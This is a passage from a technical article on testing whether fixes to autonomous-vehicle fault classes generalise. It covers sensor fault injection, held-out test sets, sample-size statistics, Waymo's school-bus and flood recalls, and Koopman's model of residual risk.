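| Neighbouring sensors only | 68,400 | One piece of debris causes each event |
| Neighbouring sensors, every triple of values | 3,420 | No failure needs more than three particular values |
| Neighbouring sensors, every pair of values | 570 | No failure needs more than two particular values |

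Even the largest set gives all the covered sensors the same level of coverage. Letting each sensor independently be clear or have any of the four levels would require 117 million tests. The set also ignores whether the material arrives suddenly or builds up over an hour. And if a monitor raises an alarm at 60% coverage, tests at 50% and 75% will not show what happens at 59%. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) addresses this last problem by adding boundary cases to a set of tests that covers every combination of two or three influential factors.

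The assumption about neighbouring sensors fails in slush, where spray can coat the front and back of a car and leave its sides fairly clean. Engineers can add such patterns by hand. The assumption behind pairwise testing is harder to correct for. A failure might require mud over the front three sensors, a cyclist at a junction, and a blockage long enough for the tracking software to lose track of the cyclist. Such a failure depends on sensor pattern, situation and duration together, and 570 tests can cover at most a fifth of the 2,850 possible combinations of the three.

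The minimum also depends on how engineers define the parameters. If they treated each sensor as a separate yes-or-no parameter, the lower limit for pairwise testing would fall to 60, but those tests might never include a case where a particular group of three sensors is blinded together. Debris is dangerous because it can blind several sensors at once, so it is better to treat the whole pattern of blinded sensors as one parameter.

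The phrase "ten driving situations" hides the most variety. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) divides a scenario into a static part, such as the road layout, and a dynamic part, the movement of everything on the road. Combinatorial methods suit the static part. The dynamic part can develop in too many ways to test them all, so most research concentrates on critical situations, such as near-collisions. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes picking specific speeds or distances from a range by random sampling, often weighted by how frequently each value occurs on real roads. The weighting keeps the tests realistic, but it produces few extreme values unless engineers add them.

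Engineers can measure how thoroughly a set of tests covers their parameters. *WM-Cov* (2026) calculates the share of values that appear for each parameter d, called Cov_d, and the share of pairs that appear, Cov_pair. It combines them as

Cov = α Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) Cov_pair

The weights w_d sum to one, and α sets the balance between single values and pairs. The score needs both parts because, in the debris example, 57 tests can include every value of every parameter but at most 27% of the pairs. A high score still shows only that the tests cover the chosen categories. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the criticism that combinatorial methods offer no systematic way to determine what level of coverage is meaningful.

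A smaller test set is more useful when each test takes longer. At 30 seconds per simulated test, 100 computers can run all 306,000 in about a day. On a test track, at ten minutes per trial, the 68,400 tests would take 475 days of continuous testing, and the 570 tests would take four days. Engineers therefore have good reason to run the broad set in simulation and keep pairwise selection for slow or expensive tests.

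### Ways to produce the cases

The cheapest way to make a debris test is to corrupt sensor data from an uneventful drive, which engineers call fault injection. Possenti and colleagues released an open-source toolkit with 94 routines for this (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar). Each fault has four levels of severity and can occur in bursts of consecutive frames, which suits simulating a bag that repeatedly covers and uncovers a sensor. The toolkit labels each frame with the fault it contains, so engineers can also use the data to train or test a monitor that detects blocked sensors.

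Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, tested BEVFusion, a network that combines camera images and lidar points into a view from above, on damaged recordings. They blurred parts of the camera images in the pattern of dirt on real lenses, and deleted lidar points at random. They scored detection by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false reports. BEVFusion scored 68.5 with clean data, 65.7 with blurred images, and 50.1 with clean images but 90% of the lidar points missing.

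The last score is a poor guide to the effect of a plastic bag. Random deletion leaves a thin scatter of points in every direction, much as heavy rain might, whereas a bag can remove a whole region. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested a version of the same network, which scored 66.9 with clean data. When they removed all the lidar data, the score fell to 0.0, although every camera still worked. The network had learned to depend on lidar so heavily that it could not use good images without it. Testing with random deletion alone would have missed this failure.

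Damaged recordings show what the car would fail to detect, but to test whether it would brake, engineers need a simulation in which the car's actions change what its sensors receive. They can start from a recorded drive and alter the speeds, positions and behaviour of other road users, but choosing each value independently will produce some implausible combinations. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review carried out with industry practitioners, describes a method that learns from real drives how the parameters vary together and then generates plausible variations. The practitioners considered it highly relevant, though it does not guarantee completeness. Ordinary drives also contain so little debris that engineers would still have to choose the fault parameters themselves.

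Simulators that reconstruct a scene from recorded images break down when the simulated car strays far from the original route. Generative simulators use a trained model to create views that no camera recorded. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's generator of interactive 3D environments. Waymo's simulator produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and its users, or describe the weather or an entire scene in words. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a flooded street with floating furniture, and a vehicle ahead with furniture balanced on top. The simulator can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation that includes lidar data.

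Mobileye has a similar tool, Genario, which starts from a diagnosed failure and generates versions with different obstacles, road layouts, lighting and weather. The descriptions of both tools come from the companies that built them, and neither company supports its claims of realism with measurements. Realism is a particular concern for debris, because a generator trained mostly on video from clean cameras may produce a convincing street, but its training data contains little about how wet mud affects a laser pulse. Engineers could use the generator to create the street and then inject the mud as a separate fault.

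Each generated scene also needs checking. If an error in the generator makes a pedestrian appear from nowhere, a collision with that pedestrian is not evidence against the car. *WM-Cov* therefore includes validity among its test categories, so that engineers record whether an outcome can be used as evidence.

Engineers can test a car with real mud on its lidar on a closed course. Koopman described such trials in 2018 as safer than testing on public roads but expensive and impossible to scale. They are most useful for checking the cheaper methods. If a simulated car detects a dummy cyclist through a muddy lidar at 30 metres and the real car detects it only at 15, engineers need to correct the simulated mud before they trust thousands of tests that use it.

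### Fault injection in Baidu's Apollo

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Tian, Ding and colleagues injected sensor faults into Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, and measured how the whole car behaved. They modelled 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults. For each fault, they generated 100 simulated scenarios on highways, city streets and intersections, and repeated the experiment ten times.

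The researchers ran every scenario first without the fault. If Apollo drove safely, they repeated the scenario with the fault, so they could attribute any new violation to the damaged sensor. Violations included collisions, speeding, running red lights, blocking other road users and failing to reach the destination. Counting the last two prevents a car from passing every test by standing still.

A fault such as a covered lens can take many forms, depending on where the material lies and how much it blocks. The researchers searched these forms with a genetic algorithm, which ranked them by how much they reduced the estimated time to a collision and how far they pushed the car from its normal path. In each round, the algorithm selected the four most dangerous forms, combined and altered their settings, and tested the new forms this produced. The search ended when the same four forms had ranked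 highest for three rounds.

A plastic bag or paper over the camera caused an average of 25.8 safety violations across the 100 scenarios, and mud spots on the lens caused 24.9. Dust caused only 1.8 and mist 0.2. Lidar faults were much more serious, with rain, snow or mud on the sensor causing 85.8 violations and misalignment causing 95. Apollo uses lidar directly to avoid obstacles, so clean camera images could not make up for bad distance measurements.

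These numbers are most useful for setting priorities. For example, a team with limited time should probably protect Apollo's lidar from mud before its camera. The numbers are not the probability that a bag will cause a crash, because the algorithm deliberately looked for the worst version of each fault, and random settings produced fewer violations.

The study is less useful for debris that covers several sensors. Tian and colleagues considered simultaneous faults rare and combined them only when one condition could cause them all. Their combinations were misalignment on bumpy roads, rain and snow on the sensors, and strong light. Strong light on both the camera and the lidar significantly increased violations because both lost the same information. No combination included a bag over both sensors, so the most dangerous part of the debris class remained untested.

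The researchers then tried to reproduce selected failures with a real vehicle. They put paper over the camera, scattered confetti on its lens, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. They used cardboard boxes as other road users. On average, 60% of the selected covered-lens failures happened again, compared with 82% for a turned lidar and 92% for strong light. The other 40% of the covered-lens failures may have been artefacts of the simulation, or the researchers may not have matched the scene closely enough. Because every trial began with a failure found in simulation, the trials could not measure how many real failures the simulator would miss.

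### Why average training loss neglects rare failures

Engineers can use the same generated cases to retrain the car. Training a neural network means adjusting it to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are, averaged over many examples. If situation i has probability pᵢ and average loss ℓᵢ, the quantity that training reduces is

L = Σ pᵢℓᵢ

*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road after a fall. Even if the network fails every time, these failures contribute to the average training loss only in proportion to their probability. Suppose that ordinary driving has an average loss of 0.1, and that a fallen rider appears in one example in a million with a loss of 100. Fallen riders then add only 0.0001 to the average. Eliminating that loss would lower the average no more than making the network 0.1% better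 at ordinary driving. If each training step uses 1,000 examples, only about one step in 1,000 includes a fallen rider.

Collecting more driving data does not change these proportions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that loss typically falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data raised to a power no greater than about 0.1. At that rate, reducing the loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ would take about 10⁴⁰ times as much data, which rules out relying on data collection alone. They also derive the 0.1 exponent for a heavy-tailed distribution in which the i-th most common situation has probability proportional to 1/i^1.25. The 1.25 is an example that fits the exponent, not a measurement of road traffic, so 10⁴⁰ is best read as an illustration.

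Targeted data changes the proportions directly. If engineers make fallen riders 1% of the training examples, each training step of 1,000 examples includes about ten of them, and their weight in the average rises 10,000-fold. In the example above, they would initially contribute 1 to the loss, ten times as much as all ordinary driving. But because fallen riders are then far more common in training than on the road, the network may start to detect them where there are none. If the 1% consists of a few clips repeated many times, the network may also memorise those clips without learning to recognise other fallen riders, so engineers need varied examples of the class for training as much as for testing.

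An older technique called boosting gives extra weight to each example that a model gets wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that one wrongly labelled image can derail it, because the model keeps "failing" on an image it has understood. They propose applying the extra weight to whole scenarios:

min over θ, max over s of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼G(s)[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable values, s for a named scenario, and G(s) for a source of varied examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y. The maximum selects the scenario with the highest average loss, and training then reduces that average. One bad label has little effect on a scenario's average loss.

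At Mobileye, an AI agent called Meteor looks for those scenarios. In one example, it hypothesised that a model was missing pedestrians unless their head, torso and legs were all visible. It then searched a driving database for people whose feet were hidden behind a car bonnet, people in draped clothing and other partly visible pedestrians. If the model does significantly worse on such clips than on average, Meteor accepts the hypothesis and adds the clips to the training data. This automates much of the work of forming a fault class, but the maximum covers only scenarios that the agent has named.

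Mobileye sells driving systems, and neither of its two May 2026 articles gives failure rates before and after this treatment. Zhang and colleagues at Tianjin University provide independent support for the general principle. They varied the share of training examples that lacked lidar data, then tested their redesigned network without lidar. It scored 5.2 mAP when no training examples lacked lidar data, 22.1 when 10% did, and 32.8 when 25% did. Larger shares brought no further improvement.

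They also found that targeting one failure made another worse. Half of the training examples had a missing sensor, so adding examples without lidar left fewer without cameras. When all of the missing-sensor examples lacked lidar, the network's score without cameras fell to 34.8, compared with 63.6 when they were evenly divided. The experiment used a failure that was unusually easy to simulate, since software can delete lidar data instantly but cannot so easily produce a realistic fallen motorcyclist. The experiment therefore supports Mobileye's argument about the share of rare examples more than its claim to generate good ones.

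### Choosing a repair

Retraining needs no new parts and may help with objects and materials that nobody listed, but it is less useful when the network's design is part of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained the original BEVFusion network on examples with missing sensors, its score without lidar rose from 0.0 to 12.1, but its score with clean data fell from 66.9 to 56.1. They then added a camera path that did not depend on lidar and a component that adjusted how much the network relied on each path. The redesigned network scored 32.8 without lidar and 68.3 with clean data.

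Training cannot recover information that the sensors did not collect. Without lidar, the redesigned network performed about as well as a camera-only detector, which scored 32.6 in the same study. This was less than half the redesigned network's normal score, and a car that has lost its lidar should not carry on at its normal speed.

A rule or monitor can make the car slow down. Koopman recommends a "doer/checker" design, in which a complex component drives the car and a simpler one, written as conventional software, is responsible for keeping it within safe limits. For debris, the checker could count the lidar points from each direction, mark any direction with too few as unknown, and limit the car to 24 miles per hour. Engineers can test this against a written requirement, regardless of whether the material is mud or a parcel label. Simple rules can also work fairly well. When Zhang and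 colleagues replaced their learned method for weighting the two camera paths with rules based on the number or spread of lidar points, the average score across five kinds of sensor failure fell only from 48.9 to about 45.

A monitor's weakness is false alarms, because lidar points can be missing for harmless reasons. Possenti and colleagues note that water on asphalt absorbs laser light and removes the returns from the ground. A monitor that simply counts points could therefore slow every car after rain. With 10,000 cars on the road, one false alarm per car every 1,000 hours of driving would mean ten unnecessary slowdowns an hour. If engineers raise the alarm threshold to prevent them, the monitor will miss more real blockages.

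Better hardware, such as a washer that removes mud, can restore the lost view. Mounting sensors further apart makes it less likely that one piece of debris will cover them all. But hardware is slow and expensive to change across a fleet, and moving a sensor also requires new calibration and perhaps new training data. In the Apollo tests, a lidar that had shifted from its expected position caused 90.6 violations across 100 scenarios, which shows how closely the software depended on the lidar's position.

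The quickest repair is to narrow the operational design domain. A company can suspend service in slush the same evening, without introducing new software faults. This works when the trigger is predictable and the company can accept losing the trips. A company can use weather forecasts to avoid snow, but it can't predict where plastic bags will blow, and excluding every windy street would leave few places to drive. A car can also start a trip in dry weather and meet snow halfway, so it still needs a safe response to blocked sensors.

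Replaying the original failure helps engineers choose a repair. If the remaining sensors recorded the cyclist clearly but the network failed to detect her, the natural choice is to retrain or redesign the network. If no sensor recorded her, the car needs a monitor that slows it down, or hardware that keeps its view clear. In the debris example, the car slowed in time once the software marked the blocked region as "unknown", so a monitor should come first. The company could suspend driving in slush until the monitor is ready, retrain the network to make better use of the remaining sensors, and move the sensors further apart on its next vehicle.

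## Checking that a fix works across the whole class

A repaired car may pass the tests it used to fail because it can now handle the whole fault class, or only because it can handle the examples its engineers used in the repair. In the debris case, suppose the engineers have retrained the network on plastic bags and mud, and added a monitor that slows the car when lidar points go missing. Every scenario on their list now ends safely. To find out whether the car would also cope with wet leaves, they need to test it on cases they did not use in the repair.

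### Holding out part of the class

Engineers can set aside test cases from the fault class before they start the repair. The team doesn't use them for training, choosing an alarm threshold or comparing designs. When the repair is final, the team tests the car on them once.

How the engineers choose the held-out cases determines what the test can show. If they generate 10,000 variants of the debris scenario and set aside a random tenth, nearly every held-out case will closely resemble a development case, with the same cardboard on the same street and the cyclist two metres further away, so a network that has memorised the cardboard will pass. Holding out every case with a particular feature makes the test more demanding. The engineers could develop the repair on bags, mud and cardboard, and hold out all the cases with leaves or packed snow. They could also hold out every case in which debris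 covers the lidar and front camera together.

Engineers can then repeat the process, holding out a different material each time, although they must redo the repair for every round. If the car handles each material without having trained on it, it will probably handle some materials that nobody listed. If it handles every material except snow, the repair may be too narrow, or snow may cause failures through another mechanism and belong in a separate fault class.

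The old software should run on the same held-out cases. If it passes them too, they don't trigger the fault, so a pass by the new software isn't evidence that the repair works. The set also needs harmless cases in which the car should carry on, such as wet asphalt that absorbs laser light. Without them, a repair that made the car drive very slowly everywhere would get a perfect score.

### What 299 clean cases support

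Suppose the car's true failure rate on the class is p. If the cases are independent, the probability that it passes n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that p is below 1% at 95% confidence, the engineers need enough cases that a car failing 1% of the time would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

They therefore need 299 cases with no failures, or 473 if they decide in advance to allow one failure and 628 if they decide in advance to allow two.

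The result holds only for the distribution that supplied the cases. If the engineers sampled equal numbers of cases for five materials on dry city streets, they have measured the car on that mixture, but slush might cause half the blockages on real roads. An overall rate can also hide a high failure rate in some cases. Suppose the car fails 15% of the time when mud covers both the lidar and the front camera, and never fails otherwise. If such cases make up 5% of the class, the overall failure rate is 0.75%, so the claim of "below 1%" is true even though the car is dangerous when mud covers both sensors. To support the claim separately for each of ten driving situations, the engineers would need 299 cases without a failure in each, or 2,990 in all.

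The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred frames from one video of a muddy lens provide little more evidence than a single case.

A held-out set becomes a weaker test as a team reuses it. A car that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 cases. If a team tries ten repairs that each leave the car with that failure rate, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If the engineers study a held-out failure and correct the car for it, that case has become part of development and they need to replace it with a new one.

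### Old tests, new faults and old mileage

When engineers debug a system until it passes a fixed set of tests, it is free only of the bugs that those tests can find. Software testers call this the pesticide paradox, a term that *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* takes from a 1990 work by Beizer, because a pesticide leaves behind the insects it cannot kill. The remaining bugs may involve situations that differ very slightly from the tested ones. For example, if every simulated bag in the test set covers the lidar within half a second, a monitor can get a perfect score and still miss dirt that builds up over an hour.

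A repair can also create a new fault, which is called fault reinjection. Retraining is especially prone to this because one network handles many situations, and adjusting it for one can change how it behaves in another. Zhang and colleagues saw this when extra training without lidar data made their network worse at driving without cameras. Tests on held-out members of the repaired class may miss the new fault because it can appear in a very different situation, so engineers also rerun a broad set of older tests, called a regression suite, to check that the car can still do what it did before. The pesticide paradox applies to this suite too, because engineers built it around faults they already knew.

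Road testing could catch some of the new faults, but only miles driven since the repair count fully. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, Waymo would need almost two and a half years to drive the 255 million miles without a death that Koopman, Kane and Black calculated in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, and it could make no safety-relevant change to the software during that time. The two Waymo releases at the centre of the school-bus recall came eleven weeks apart, long enough to drive about 22 million miles.

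A company can try to preserve some of the value of the miles driven before a change by showing that the change affects only a small, isolated part of the software. *Missing Rare Events* allows arguments that combine road testing with rigorous engineering analysis, but rejects assuming without support that a repair did no harm. That assumption is hard to defend for a retrained network because engineers may be unable to say what else has changed.

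### The Waymo school-bus case

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side. Under Texas law, drivers who approach a stopped bus showing these signals must stop and stay stopped.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. It considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened, given how many miles Waymo's cars were driving.

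The Austin school district's bus cameras had recorded many of them. The district had documented 19 by 24 November, when NHTSA official Tanya Topka wrote to Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). In one, a Waymo drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to the district's letter, quoted in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

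Waymo explained the failure in a filing with the regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from obstructing "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After this change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car forward to clear the path. Waymo says the features existed before the August release but caused this behaviour only after it.

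In a Waymo case that closely resembles fault reinjection, a change to the prediction software made an existing rule about giving way dangerous. Waymo does not say whether the change was itself a repair. A test of prediction alone might have shown an improvement, because the danger came from how the rest of the software used the new predictions.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in cars passing buses. An internal safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The update was meant to stop the software from giving clearing the way priority over staying stopped for a bus. It also made other changes to how the cars behaved around stopped school buses. Waymo says it validated the update successfully but does not describe the tests.

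On 10 December, the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions and 12 citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. Because every car already had the update, the recall required no further repair.

### What happened after the fix

The Austin district was already disputing that the update worked. It told NHTSA that five of its incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Waymo had only begun installing the update on 5 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old version. The district also asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours, but a district spokesperson told CBS News that the company had refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school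 buses*).

Waymo and the district tried to work together on the problem, meeting in December to discuss collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). On 29 March 2026, Wired published an article headlined *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop for School Buses*. The headline added that it had not worked. Koopman cites the article as an example of training that may fail to fix an edge case.

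The violations continued into the new year. By mid-January, the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. CBS News reported at least four since the November update. On 23 January, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements but cannot enforce them, opened its own investigation.

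*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, describes one of these later incidents in detail. On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was loading students. The car was travelling in the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who answers the car's requests for help: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

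In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall remedy was adequate and why incidents had continued. NHTSA said most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo reported finishing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

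A majority of incidents after the update does not mean that the cars became worse. The faulty release was in broad use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the later period may be much longer. Comparing the two periods requires the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars met in each. NHTSA withheld even the total number of incidents, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) on the blog Bot Mutiny.

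The Austin figures are weak evidence of some improvement. The district counted 19 violations in roughly the first three months of the school year and five more in the next seven weeks, which included the winter holidays. The rate fell from about six a month to about three, but the numbers are small and the amount of Waymo traffic near Austin's buses may have changed.

### Why the violations may have continued

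The simplest explanation is that several faults made the cars pass buses and the update removed only one. Waymo traced the fault to its release of 20 August, but *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Atlanta schools' count of violations goes back to May 2025. *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* (FOX 7 Austin) reports that Austin's count starts with the first week of classes in August, which was about a month before Waymo deployed the release broadly. If any of those cars passed a bus before receiving the release, something else must have caused that violation. "Passing a stopped school bus" would then be a class of failures with the same outcome but different causes, and correctly fixing one cause would leave the others in place.

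In the incident of 12 January, the car stopped without deciding that it was in the way, so the fault that Waymo described in its recall may have played no part. The immediate error was the remote assistant's answer to the car's question. Retraining the car to stop more reliably would not have corrected that answer, but a car that recognised the signals with confidence might not have needed to ask. A test of the whole class would therefore have to include the remote assistants as well as the software, because tests that always gave the car the correct answer would have missed this failure.

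Alternatively, the training data may have included too few kinds of bus signal. Buses differ in the design and flashing pattern of their lights, and a car's cameras may view them at an angle or in low sun. This would explain why Waymo was interested in collecting data on light patterns. It would also make Austin's buses a useful but limited source of examples. A network trained on them might improve in Austin and still fail with a different bus in Atlanta, so Waymo would need to test it on buses from districts that had supplied no training data.

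More generally, Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning makes it easier to get sophisticated behaviour with less initial engineering but harder to remove bad behaviour later, though he labels this as speculation. In software with separate parts, engineers may be able to find the rule that sends the car past the bus and change it. An end-to-end network may contain no such rule, so engineers have to guess which extra examples will change the behaviour, retrain the network and see what happens.

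The public evidence does not settle whether this happened at Waymo. In its recall filing, the company mentions a method for predicting intentions and features for keeping out of the way, and says it changed how the software ranked two considerations. That sounds more like repairing an identifiable part than retraining a single large network, which counts against Koopman's conjecture as an explanation of the original fault. It is weak evidence about the later incidents, which may have had other causes. A direct test would train an end-to-end system and a modular one on the same additional examples of school buses, then compare them on buses that neither had trained on. Koopman cites no such experiment and writes that the question is still open.

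Waymo has not said that the November update consisted of retraining, so the update's failure to prevent later violations cannot show that retraining failed to generalise. The attempt to collect data with the district is more relevant, but it was a single attempt, and it could have failed because there were too few examples, because they were the wrong ones, or because recognising the lights was never the main problem.

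The update may also have worked fairly well and still allowed violations, because the cars meet so many buses. In January 2026, Waymo said its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Suppose the figure was 2,000. The cars would then have had 16,000 encounters in the eight weeks after 17 November, and four violations would be a rate of one in 4,000. At that rate, a car would pass 299 randomly chosen encounters without a violation 93% of the time. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 4,000, Waymo would need about 12,000 encounters with no violations.

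The true rate at stopped buses was probably higher than this, because the calculation uses only the known violations in Austin and many of the encounters may have been with moving buses. But it still shows why sampling ordinary encounters is an inefficient test. Waymo could learn more from a few hundred cases built around the fault, with buses stopped on either side of the road, cars queuing behind the Waymo, and other traffic that the software could classify as blocked by the Waymo.

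Waymo also argues that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and points out that Austin used to record more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year. That number cannot support the comparison by itself, because far more people than Waymos drive past Austin's buses. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the fix worked, because a car could pass buses illegally less often than people do and still have the fault its manufacturer has declared repaired.

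### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo at first relied on a different kind of repair for flooding, restricting where and when its cars could drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The car detected the water, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

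Waymo introduced new restrictions the same day, using weather controls and changes to its maps, and then recalled 3,791 vehicles. It called the restrictions an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one.

The interim remedy failed a month later. On 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta and trapped an empty Waymo. The water arrived before the National Weather Service issued any flood alert and before any of Waymo's other triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

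Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, got stuck three times during one Waymo ride, as the newspaper reported in *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The car first tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and later chose the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. Remote staff had to reverse it out of the water twice.

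The interim restrictions covered floods that Waymo could foresee, but the original failure was that the car drove into water it had detected. A burst water main could flood a road in clear weather, and Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to one. Waymo could have checked the restrictions against records of past flash floods by counting how often an alert came before the water. This test would not have needed a car, and it might have shown that the restrictions covered only part of the fault class.

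Waymo had suspended service in six American cities by 25 May, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). The problem returned on 18 November, when several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and blocked traffic, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. This time Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but it did not pause the service until about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Either the cars had the final remedy and it did not cover these streets, or they did not have it and seven months of interim restrictions had still left some cars exposed to floods that the company expected.

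Waymo has had similar trouble on freeways. In June 2026, it recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). It returned to freeways that summer, but in November California banned its cars from freeways after several had entered closed construction zones, including three in Burlingame, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall, for closed freeway lanes, with the remedy still unfinished. Any of these incidents that happened after the summer return belonged to the class Waymo had named in June, so defining the class more broadly would not have been enough to prevent them.

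## How much safety a generalised fix buys

Fixing a fault class can't remove more danger than the class was causing. Waymo's recalls suggest that fixes are often partial in practice. Even perfect fixes may achieve little if the engineers never encounter most of the types of surprise that endanger the car. Koopman's 2018 slides illustrate this with two invented cases that differ only in how many types the danger is spread across.

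### Koopman's two cases

In both cases, a new car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average, and its developers drive a billion test miles. Koopman got the billion-mile figure by assuming one critical mishap per 100 million miles and a test ten times that distance. He estimates that a billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

In the first case, the danger comes from 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The test cars encounter each type about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. In the second case, the danger comes from 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The test cars encounter only about 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

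Both results follow from one formula. Suppose there are N types, each occurring at random at a rate of r per mile. The chance that a given type fails to appear in T miles is e^(−rT). If engineers permanently fix each type the first time they see it, the average residual surprise rate, meaning the unsafe surprises per mile that remain after all fixes so far, is

R = N r e^(−rT)

In the first case rT = 10, so 0.0045% of the original danger remains and the average interval becomes 22 billion miles. That figure is an average across many such test programmes. About 99.5% of them would find all 100 types, and most of the others would miss just one, leaving a surprise every 100 million miles. In the second case rT = 0.01, so 99% of the danger remains, even though the second team makes about 995 separate repairs, ten times as many as the first.

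### Adding fault classes

Now suppose that the types in the second case fall into classes of k types each, and that seeing any one member lets the engineers fix the whole class. A class survives the test only if none of its members appears, which has a probability of e^(−krT). The average residual rate becomes

R = N r e^(−krT)

| Types per class (k) | Number of classes | Danger left after a billion miles | Miles between surprises |
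|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 99% | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 90% | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 37% | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0045% | 22 billion |

If each class contains 1,000 types, the second case becomes the same as the first. Together, 1,000 types that each occur once per 100 billion miles occur once per 100 million miles, so the test cars encounter at least one member of nearly every class.

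Generalising to small classes adds almost no safety. The improvement becomes large around krT = 1, where the test cars meet an average of one member of each class, which here requires 100 types per class. A team that sees a plastic bag and groups ten kinds of debris into a class is being sensible, but if each kind is this rare, the team will not have seen any member of most other classes and so will have had no reason to form them.

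Fixing whole classes also saves time. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week by spring 2026, according to EVwire. At that pace, a fleet would need about 330 years to halve the danger in Koopman's second case if each repair fixed a single type, but a little over three years if each repair fixed a class of 100 types.

These figures assume that every repair works on the entire class. If a repair removes only a fraction f of it, the share of the danger left is

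1 − f(1 − e^(−krT))

With k = 100 and f = 0.8, the interval after a billion miles is 2.0 million miles instead of 2.7 million. The loss is much greater for wide classes. At k = 1,000, the same 80% success rate cuts the interval from 22 billion miles to 5 million, because the unfixed fifth of each class accounts for nearly all the remaining danger. A team that kept making repairs would do better. The leftover members of one such class would appear about once every 500 million miles, so the test cars might well encounter one, and the engineers could try the fix again.

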